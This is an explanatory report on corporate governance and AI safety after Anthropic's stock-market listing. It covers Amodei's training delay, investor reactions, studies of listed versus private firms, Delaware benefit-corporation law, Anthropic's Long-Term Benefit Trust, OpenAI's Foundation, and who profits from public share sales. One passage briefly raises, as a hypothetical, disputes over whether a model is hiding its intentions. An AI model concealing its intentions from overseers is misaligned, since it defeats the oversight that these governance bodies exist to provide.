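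Anthropic made its first large decision as a listed company on 30 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Dario Amodei delayed training the next generation of models by at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build models to safety and security work. Amodei proposed that every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days.

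Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

This is the best evidence so far that a listed developer can slow down voluntarily, but Anthropic may have made part of the decision before it listed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the company had already put off training a new base model for over a month to guard against model theft. If that was the start of the same delay, IPO investors had been told about some of it.

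### What investors did

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after Amodei's announcement. They closed at $106.45, up 15.86%, which added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Three days later, the share price was $121.

The $190 billion gain doesn't show that investors were rewarding safety, because the shares could have risen for other reasons. They had fallen below the offer price the week before, so some investors were probably buying because the shares looked cheap. Alphabet rose 7.4% the same day, and the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. Reuters had also just reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the shares of several cybersecurity companies rose by between 8% and 12%. Some investors may have taken that report as a sign of how capable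 Anthropic's models had become, rather than how cautious the company was.

Even if investors had disliked the delay, the effect on the share price might have been too small to see. Suppose they discount future profits by 10% a year and expect a six-week delay to push all of Anthropic's profits back by six weeks. The company would then be worth about 1.1% less, or roughly $14 billion at its value before the announcement. Anthropic's shares have often moved by more than that in an hour. The loss would be larger if investors thought a rival would use the six weeks to take customers permanently.

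The earlier falls in the share price are no more informative about safety. Dina reports that the shares slid more than 10% on their second day as investors sold AI companies generally, and Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) also describes a lack of enthusiasm for the sector. After so few weeks of trading and such large swings, we can conclude only that investors have not yet visibly punished Anthropic for caution. Amodei promised on the first day of trading that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". A longer delay, announced alongside disappointing sales, would be a much harder test of that promise.

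### What happened in older industries

Many companies in other industries have gone public, so economists can compare hundreds of them. They have mostly studied pollution and workplace injuries, which government agencies record.

Theory doesn't settle the question. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predict an "amoral drift" at listed companies, because shareholders who each hold a tiny part of a company feel little responsibility for what it does. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Someone who owns a small part of a polluting company bears little of the cleanup cost but breathes the same air as everyone else, and so wants the company to spend more on avoiding pollution than a large owner would.

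In that model, a person's interests match society's when their share of the company equals their share of the population. If society means the whole world, the matching stake in Anthropic would be worth just under $200. A co-founder with $20 billion of shares has about 100 million times as much to lose from an expensive precaution as someone with that stake, but no more to lose if an AI model causes a disaster that hits everybody equally. A listing creates many shareholders with stakes that small, but this supports listing only where they can decide a vote, which they can't at Anthropic.

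Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, examined this question using greenhouse gas emissions. They matched 2,345 US companies to the facilities that the Environmental Protection Agency regulates, and used data from 2007 to 2016 for the companies that had to report emissions. They compared listed companies with private ones in the same industry and state, adjusting for size, debt and how much equipment the companies owned.

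Independent private companies emitted about 33% less greenhouse gas than comparable listed ones, and about 72% less among the largest emitters. They were also less likely to incur environmental penalties, though that result was weaker when the researchers paired each private company with a similar listed one. Emissions are a good test here because the harm is spread across the whole world and the company bears little of it.

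The result applies less well to AI than it first appears. Private companies owned by private equity funds polluted about as much as listed ones, although they made up only 2.3% of the companies with emissions data, so a real difference could have gone undetected. OpenAI, with more than $180 billion of investors' money, looks more like a company owned by private equity than like an independent family business. Many of the private energy companies were cooperatives owned by their customers, a structure no frontier developer has. The result also depends on the statistical adjustments. Without them, listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue than independent private ones.

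Shive and Forster also looked for the reason by comparing listed companies with each other. Companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news tended to emit more, which fits the idea that short-term pressure raises emissions. Takeover defences made no measurable difference. If the same holds for AI, founder control blocks takeover pressure, which matters less than short-term pressure over earnings.

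Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied quarterly pressure more directly. They took injury records from US workplaces and checked whether each workplace's parent company had missed analysts' earnings forecasts, beaten them comfortably, or only just met them. Companies that only just meet a forecast are the most likely to have strained to reach it. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, reports a sample of 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces.

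Companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies, according to OHS Insider. About one in 24 of their workers was injured in a year, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending, such as training and supervision.

Caskey and Ozel studied only listed companies, so their results don't show that private companies are safer. The injured people were employees, who know something about the danger and can complain, unlike most of the people an AI system might harm. Longer hours could also have produced both the injuries and the extra earnings without anyone consciously trading safety for an earnings target. Still, an AI developer could easily cut safety work to meet a target, because nobody outside would see a team shorten its tests in the last two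 weeks of a quarter.

The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Injuries cost companies more in all three settings, and managers under the same pressure from investors apparently took more care as a result.

In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found the opposite effect. Workers at listed companies had fewer injuries than workers at comparable private ones. The unadjusted rates in the study's online appendix were 8.39 injuries per 100 full-time workers a year at listed companies and 9.10 at private ones, a gap of about 8%.

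The explanation is that listing made companies more conspicuous, and reporters and government inspectors used their existing powers to hold them to account. Shareholders had little to do with it. Liang and colleagues found that reporters paid more attention to safety at listed companies than at private ones, and that injuries rose more at listed companies after local newspapers closed. Inspectors also made more unscheduled visits to listed companies and imposed larger penalties for the violations they found.

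Analysts may improve safety as well as harm it. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, compared listed companies that many analysts followed with those that few did. Being in the top quarter of coverage rather than the bottom was associated with 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, about 16% of the average. To check that analysts weren't just choosing safer companies, the researchers also looked at companies that lost analysts because a brokerage had closed or merged. Injuries there were about 33% higher than at similar workplaces. That figure looks suspiciously large, since a company usually loses only about one analyst when a brokerage closes, but it also links less coverage to more injuries.

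The worst result comes from coal mining. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) compared mines under listed and private owners and found that safety deteriorated "dramatically" under listed ownership, chiefly in the mines where productivity rose most. They link this partly to private owners' ties with the communities around the mines.

Inspections may explain why coal differs from the other industries. US law requires federal inspectors to visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year, whoever owns it. Listing a mine's owner therefore adds pressure from investors but can't add much inspection. In most other industries, inspectors can visit only a small fraction of workplaces, and they are more likely to visit those of a well-known company.

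If that is right, a listing's effect on AI safety depends heavily on whether any agency has the power to inspect developers and uses it more on the listed ones. Reporters can already scrutinize developers, and Anthropic's IPO brought it a great deal of attention. But an untested risk in a model, unlike injuries to workers, gives reporters nothing to count until something goes wrong.

### Listed and private developers in the AI Safety Index

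The closest thing to a direct comparison of AI developers comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it collects evidence on developers' safety practices and asks independent experts to grade them. The latest edition, from July 2026, uses evidence up to 3 June, just before SpaceX listed. The grades convert to a scale where a C is 2.0 and the maximum is 4.3.

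| Developer | Listed on 3 June 2026? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Alphabet | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes, through Alibaba | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 |

The listed developers average 1.27 and the unlisted ones 1.28. Private companies take the top two places and the bottom three.

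Nine companies are far too few to separate the effect of a listing from their other differences. Moving Anthropic and xAI into the listed group, where they now belong, raises that group's average to 1.40 and lowers the private companies' average to 1.03. Listed developers would then look safer, although none of the nine had changed its practices. The companies also differ in nationality, wealth and age. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the top three might score well because they are American or because they are the richest and most experienced, and declined to guess which.

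The scores also partly measure how much companies publish. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents and could not verify what developers told it. Five companies answered its questionnaire, three of them listed and two private. A secretive developer with good practices would score badly, and listed companies are more used to disclosing information.

The experts' finding about broken promises is more informative than the averages because it concerns the same kind of decision at each company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. The two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, made their pledges conditional on what competitors did, while Krishan reports that the two listed ones abandoned theirs. That difference fits the view that listed companies find restraint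 harder, but the comparison covers only two companies of each kind, and all four compete with one another.

Comparing each developer with its own earlier record would avoid some of these problems. Future editions will cover Anthropic and xAI as part of the listed market, so readers can see whether their scores change. xAI's scores will still need careful interpretation, because it had already fallen from fourth place to seventh between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, before SpaceX shares traded on an exchange.

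## Can a developer's mission still be enforced once its shares trade?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a public purpose into its charter. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work people can) benefits everyone. Because both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, their directors must balance that purpose against other interests, including shareholders' returns.

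The mission constrains directors only if someone can act when they neglect it. Shareholders can sue. Each company also has people with the power to put its mission above its investors' wishes, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise those people at OpenAI.

### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to anyone else on account of the public benefit. A person who loses their savings in an AI-assisted hack might sue the developer for negligence, but couldn't ask a court to enforce its mission.

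To sue, shareholders must hold a minimum stake, individually or as a group. The minimum is 2% of the shares in a private company, and 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, in a listed one. When Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, 2% was worth $19.3 billion. The listing lowered the minimum to $2 million, or about 16,500 shares at the 3 December price.

Before the listing, Amazon and Google could each have sued alone, but hardly any other shareholder could. Even the co-founders appeared to own slightly less than the required 2% each, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by two Harvard legal scholars (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Now a thousand people with $2,000 of shares each could sue together. A charity worried about AI safety could also buy $2 million of shares, sue, and sell them when the case ended.

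### Why they would probably lose

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law protects a director whose decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's board approves a release although the safety team says the tests were too short, and shareholders sue, claiming the board put revenue ahead of humanity. If the directors had read the warning, discussed it and had no personal conflict, they would win as long as some sensible person could have made the same choice, even if the judge thought the release unwise.

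Delaware added a rule in 2020 that owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A co-founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock can therefore vote on a delay that might reduce the value of that stock by a tenth.

Shareholders who did win would seldom collect any money. A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for decisions in which they had no conflict of interest, and Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's charter does so. Few law firms that work for a share of the damages would take a case that could end only in an order for the board to reconsider.

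An older Delaware rule gives shareholders a better chance, and it doesn't require a $2 million stake. Directors of any company must make a good-faith effort to monitor the dangers most central to its business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, a private ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 Max crashes ended in a $237.5 million settlement. An AI developer's directors would risk the same claim if they never asked for safety reports. But the rule covers only the failure to monitor, so directors who study a danger and decide to accept it are mostly safe from such suits.

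### The first ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and its courts first ruled on the duties of such a company's directors on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students and ran short of cash in early 2025. Morris Nichols' *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) describes a $20 million rescue by MPower's two largest lenders, which raised their stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. (The firm represented one of the lenders.) Because one lender had two people on MPower's board, the board left the negotiations to an independent committee. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee hadn't properly checked whether anyone would offer more.

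In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty. They "can and must" balance price against the company's purpose and the people it affects, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) put it. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, the judge suggested that courts might review such sales more strictly, under what he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but he didn't need to define it because section 365 was enough to decide the case. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that he dismissed the case with prejudice, so the shareholders can't file the same claims again.

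The ruling also made the protection that section 365 gives directors harder to overcome. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the judge read the phrase about sound judgment to mean corporate waste, which is roughly giving away the company's assets for next to nothing. A reckless release that earned billions would hardly count as waste.

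These shareholders wanted more money, and nobody in the case argued that MPower had neglected its students. The decision helps a developer that wants to pause, because its directors can accept a lower return for the sake of the mission. The same protection would presumably cover directors who favoured profit, provided they had considered the mission first. Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm advised Anthropic on its IPO, welcome the "significant protection and flexibility" that boards receive. A shareholder hoping to enforce Anthropic's mission would have less reason to welcome it.

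Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its mission in 2024, claiming that two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had broken their founding agreement. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

### Anthropic's trustees

Because lawsuits offer so little, the mission depends mostly on the people appointed to protect it. At Anthropic, these are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the Trust can stop company decisions. The trustees can do this only indirectly, through the directors they elect and the advice they give. Popular AI points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over strategy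 or daily management.

The lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) described the original terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The table compares those terms with the ones in the prospectus.

| | 2023 terms | After the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the Trust elects | One of five, rising in stages to three | Four of seven |
| Who chooses new trustees | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Existing trustees, after notifying a board committee |
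| Length of a trustee's term | One year | One year, renewable without limit |
| Who can overrule the Trust | A large majority of shareholders, growing over time | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

The Trust has been slow to use its power over the board. It was due to gain its third seat in May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised that amount well before then, but only announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to his own question about whether the Trust really elected most of the board.

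The Trust's directors soon lost their majority when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops reviewed the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The vacancy left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holding the deciding vote in a tie. For about five months, he could have won any vote that split the board along those lines.

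Outsiders could not be sure which directors the Trust had chosen. Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the Trust's four and Chris Liddell among the shareholders' choices. Five months later, loops listed Amodei as a shareholder choice and Liddell as a Trust choice, having inferred Liddell's place by elimination. The listing has made this clearer, because Anthropic had to explain its governance in the prospectus. The Trust's majority is still limited because, according to Zinner, one of its four seats needs an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval can keep refusing, the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

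In another respect, the Trust's directors have gained power. An earlier charter said certain decisions might need either the consent of the director elected by preferred investors or the votes of 61% of the board. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the directors chosen by the Trust could not have made those decisions alone. Anthropic had removed that clause by October, loops found.

The most important question is who can overrule the Trust, and for years Anthropic described this only vaguely. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post, reported some of the voting thresholds in the charter at that time. By October 2026 the charter gave shareholders no way to override the Trust without its consent, so loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

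Since the IPO, outside investors have had little chance of overruling the Trust against the founders' wishes, because the founders control about 60% of the general vote. Even if only Class A shares were counted, the founders' one-fifth of those shares would be enough to block any proposal that needed more than about 80%.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports his view. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on aligning AI with human intentions. In January 2026 the three trustees had backgrounds in global health, law and national security. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new appointment five days before Anthropic published the prospectus. People with these backgrounds can tell whether managers are being evasive. They would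 find it harder to judge a dispute over whether a model is hiding its intentions, and would have to rely on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic.

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its purpose at least every two years. Anthropic has promised to do so annually, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with public commentary from the Trust's trustees. But the company decides what counts as success, and nothing happens automatically if it falls short.

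### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

Those who can enforce OpenAI's mission have more power than those who can enforce Anthropic's, because OpenAI began as a charity and state officials can stop a charity from giving up its purpose. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to make its nonprofit an ordinary shareholder with no control over the business. The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talking to both offices, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control in May 2025.

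The two attorneys general set out their conditions that October, in a statement from Delaware and a memorandum with California. Fried and Reiter describe the main ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

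Anthropic has nothing this strict. Its directors may consider profit in every decision, including those about safety, and the Trust has no committee that can block a release. The Trust isn't a charity, so it lacks the state supervision that charities normally get. Its 2023 terms leave enforcement to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

An obvious weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. When the company adopted the structure, all but one of the Foundation's directors also became directors of the company. They can hardly supervise their own decisions independently, so much of that work falls to the committee's chair.

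None of the attorneys general's conditions depends on who owns OpenAI's shares, so all of them would still apply after an IPO unless the two officials agreed to change them. A listing would lower the stake needed for a lawsuit, as it did at Anthropic. It would also weaken the power of shareholders other than the Foundation to remove directors. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can now remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. In October 2025, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, and employees and other investors owned 47%. Microsoft therefore had about 36% of the shares outside the Foundation, enough to block a removal alone if each share had one vote. Gathering two-thirds of the votes would be even harder among millions of small holders. If they succeeded, the Foundation could replace the dismissed directors immediately.

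Foundations already control some large listed companies. The Hershey Trust controls the American chocolate maker and uses the income to run a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company and pays for medical research. Fried and Reiter argue that neither example offers OpenAI's investors much reassurance, because both foundations need their companies to make money. Before Anthropic's IPO, almost no listed company had a guardian whose mission might require the company to earn less.

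### When guardians defeat their own purpose

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all want growth and guardians have nothing to gain by resisting. Fried and Reiter think guardians can also do too much. Guardians answer to nobody, so they lose little by making a bad decision, which may hurt the mission as well as the investors. Fried and Reiter's paper draws on the only two companies they could find that had such guardians and no way for investors to remove them.

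When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors, who wanted to end sales in Israel, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream there. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

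The cost to investors is less certain. Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of market value in the months after the announcement, but the boycott wasn't the only cause. Unilever was also warning of rising costs, and its shares fell in January 2022 when investors disliked its bid for a consumer health business. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a related arbitration.

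The other company was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive in a video call on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Some directors apparently thought he was rushing products out and telling them too little. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, heard about the dismissal moments beforehand.

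OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company fail. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". The director had a point legally, because OpenAI had warned its investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and had told them that the mission came before profit.

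The directors lost anyway. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss him, and Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Altman returned on 22 November, and all but one of the remaining directors agreed to leave. Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI, later left to start their own companies. Fried told Gioino that the directors' attempt to increase safety at OpenAI seemed to have reduced it.

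The paper's remedy is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Guardians who know they can be dismissed will avoid extreme decisions, so investors should rarely have to use it. Fried and Reiter think this is why Anthropic was less likely than OpenAI to have a crisis of this kind.

### Would a kill switch empty the mission?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the opposite complaint. If shareholders can overrule or abolish the Trust, it may be unable to act against their wishes, and Anthropic had not publicly shown otherwise. On this view, the deterrence Fried and Reiter praise is the problem. Trustees who expect to lose a fight over an expensive delay won't start that fight, and the public will never know they considered it.

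The two failures fit AI Lab Watch's worry better, though both sides can claim support from them. The guardians at both companies had strong legal protection, and investors had no formal power to override them, but they were easily defeated once the people with the money or the skills turned against them. OpenAI's directors held out for five days. Ben & Jerry's directors lasted until Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in late 2025. Magnum set a nine-year term limit that disqualified three of them, including the chair, and the others resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. They have challenged the changes in court.

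Two cases can't settle much, and Fried and Reiter concede that OpenAI's directors may have had motives other than safety. No one can know how safe OpenAI would have been under a different chief executive. Still, the paper argues persuasively for the narrower point that if guardians are going to lose a serious fight anyway, an agreed procedure with a high threshold is better than a weekend in which a company nearly collapses.

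The hardest case is one in which the guardians are right and the delay is expensive. Fried and Reiter doubt that a large majority of investors would dismiss guardians while humanity was really at risk, and they expect some to hold back for fear of public criticism. But investors probably couldn't recognize the danger. METR could publish little of the strongest evidence on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so shareholders would be comparing a loss they could see in the share price with a risk they had to take on trust. Investors are most likely to try to dismiss guardians when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is for new AI models.

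Fried and Reiter wrote in May about investors' power to overrule the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, the founders and employees hold that power now that Anthropic has listed. That could help a cautious Trust, since people who joined Anthropic because of its mission may tolerate a delay that fund managers would not. But the Trust exists largely to supervise the people who run the company, and they can now overrule it if enough of their staff agree. The employees' vote is therefore an important check. Staff who worry about a model could refuse to vote with the founders, although their own shares give them a reason to go along.

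So far the guardians' influence is hard to see. The clearest acts of restraint this autumn were OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief explained, and Anthropic's delay in training its next models, which Dario Amodei announced. The guardians may have pressed for both in private or had nothing to do with either.

Guardians could also answer to someone other than investors. The attorneys general can challenge OpenAI's Foundation if it neglects its mission, so Fried and Reiter's claim that guardians answer only to themselves is too strong in OpenAI's case. The attorneys general also won the clearest victory so far for a developer's mission when they stopped OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control. They own no shares, so they would not lose money by enforcing the mission. But Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, staff or political influence to supervise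 the Foundation year after year, which is much harder than blocking one proposal that needs their consent.

Even excellent guardians can restrain only their own company. If OpenAI's safety committee blocked a profitable model, a rival without guardians could release something similar. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to adopt such guardians, and Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati did so at the companies they founded.

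### The terms OpenAI might ask for

Fried expects the conditions set by the attorneys general to come under pressure as OpenAI prepares to list. He told Gioino in June that if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked the two attorneys general to modify the agreement, and that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

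OpenAI might ask that its directors be allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests again when they decide questions of safety. It might also ask for a narrower definition of those questions, since almost any decision about an AI model involves safety somehow, or for a kill switch like the one Anthropic had before its IPO. Each change would make the shares easier to sell and give the directors more freedom to put growth first.

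Both attorneys general are elected, and both states voted for the office in November 2026. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, as it now expects, the officials who consider any such request will have just begun their terms. They could refuse, as their offices in effect did in 2025.

Anthropic's IPO makes a refusal easier to defend. Investors bought its shares even though the Trust elects most of the board, so a developer with guardians can evidently still sell shares. OpenAI could reply that its own terms are stricter, because its directors, unlike Anthropic's, are barred from considering profit in some decisions.

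## Who gains when an AI developer's shares are sold to the public?

Sam Altman, who has said little in favour of listing OpenAI, has said that it would let the public share in the value the company creates. Anthropic's listing let anyone with a brokerage account buy shares, but by then earlier owners had made most of the gains, and many people have no savings to invest.

### What the company was worth before the public could buy

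US law largely reserves investments in private companies for "accredited" investors, broadly people who earn over $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million besides their home. The SEC estimated that just under a fifth of US households qualified in 2022. Anthropic raised most of its money from large funds and companies anyway. The table shows how investors valued Anthropic in successive funding rounds and at the listing.

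| Date | Anthropic's value | Compared with the first day's close |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 4% |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 10% |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 22% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 55% |
| November 2026, offer price | about $1.5 trillion | 86% |
| 19 November 2026, close | about $1.75 trillion | 100% |

These figures overstate the profit, because each valuation includes the money investors had just put in. The November sales alone brought Anthropic more than $100 billion in cash. Even so, someone who invested in February had more than tripled their money by the first day's close. Someone who bought at the offer price of $83 had made 17%. People who had to wait for trading to open paid about $111.50 and were down 13% by the close.

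Earlier technology companies listed when they were much smaller. Microsoft was worth under $1 billion in 1986 and Google about $23 billion in 2004, so the public could own them through most of their growth. Alphabet's value has since risen more than a hundredfold. If Anthropic grew as much from its offer price, it would be worth over $150 trillion, more than the entire US stock market, which *American Households Own More of the Stock Market* (Ehsan, 2026) puts at $123.7 trillion in June. Companies wait longer now because, as Axios explained in April, they can raise money and let staff sell shares without listing.

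Ordinary savers already had some indirect exposure to Anthropic before November. Amazon and Google invested in the company years ago, and their 3.7 billion shares were worth about $360 billion at the first day's close. Anyone with a broad index fund owned a little of that stake. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which pays pensions to Canadian teachers, invested directly in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round.

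### Who got shares at the offer price

When shares jump on the first day, the profit goes to the investors whom the company and its banks allowed to buy beforehand. Large funds usually get most of the shares. The Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, reports that individuals normally get 5% to 10%, and that SpaceX at first aimed to give them up to 30%.

SpaceX sold about 20% of its offering to small buyers, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026). That was roughly $17 billion of an offering that totaled $86.2 billion including the banks' extra shares. Every eligible customer who asked for shares through five large US brokers got at least one. The Star-Telegram adds that most small buyers received a fraction of what they ordered, and that brokers may shut customers out of future offerings if they sell too soon.

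Small investors in Europe got few of the shares SpaceX sold. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Is Said to Allocate $600 Million to European Retail* (2026) reports that those in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland ordered almost $2.5 billion of shares and got about $600 million, or 0.7% of the offering. In Britain, about 100,000 people spent £271 million, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*. Those who applied for up to $2,700 of shares got all of them and made a paper profit of more than £350 on the first day.

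Anthropic considered a similar allocation. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, quotes a PitchBook analyst who called small investors' money "less sensitive to price". Reserving shares for these investors can therefore help the seller get a higher price, as well as benefiting the buyers. Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026) reported on the day of the listing that small investors had received about 15% of the shares, which would be some $12 billion of the original offering.

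At the first day's close, those buyers had made about $2.1 billion between them, equal to about 0.15% of the roughly $1.37 trillion rise in Anthropic's value since February. The co-founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of their own shares in the offering, according to Dina.

### How the shares reach people who never chose them

Far more people will own a listed developer through a fund than will buy its shares themselves. In the United States, this usually starts when an employer pays part of a worker's wages into a retirement account, often a 401(k), which invests in a fund. Ehsan reports that at one large provider, 63% of workers had all their savings in a target-date fund, which holds a mix of shares and bonds suited to the year they expect to retire. Target-date funds often hold index funds, through which many of these savers will indirectly own shares in Anthropic.

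The Investment Company Institute's *ICI Report Shows Mutual Funds Key Driver of Expanding Pool* found that 56.4% of US households owned investment funds in 2025. Mutual funds were the most common kind, and 73% of households with mutual funds held them in a workplace plan.

Each saver's stake will be small. One estimate is that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100, which hold $800 billion, will buy $6 billion of Anthropic stock this month. If so, a person with $10,000 in such a fund will own about $75 of Anthropic.

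### Who owns shares

Every three years, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveys families' finances. Using the latest survey, Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports that 56% of families owned shares in some form, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% owned any company's shares directly. The typical direct holding was $30,000, but the average was $524,300 because a few families own far more than the rest.

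Many families counted as stock owners hold little stock. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that the typical holding among owners in the poorer half of families was $12,600 in the 2022 survey.

The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* estimates that the least wealthy half of households held 1.1% of these assets in the first quarter of 2026. A companion series puts the next 40% at 11.6%, which leaves 87.3% for the wealthiest tenth.

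| Households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 87.3% |
| (of which the richest 1%) | about half of the total |
| Next 40% | 11.6% |
| Poorer half | 1.1% |

The figure for the richest 1% is approximate and comes from Federal Reserve data that end in early 2024. The richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. That is about $100 million per household.

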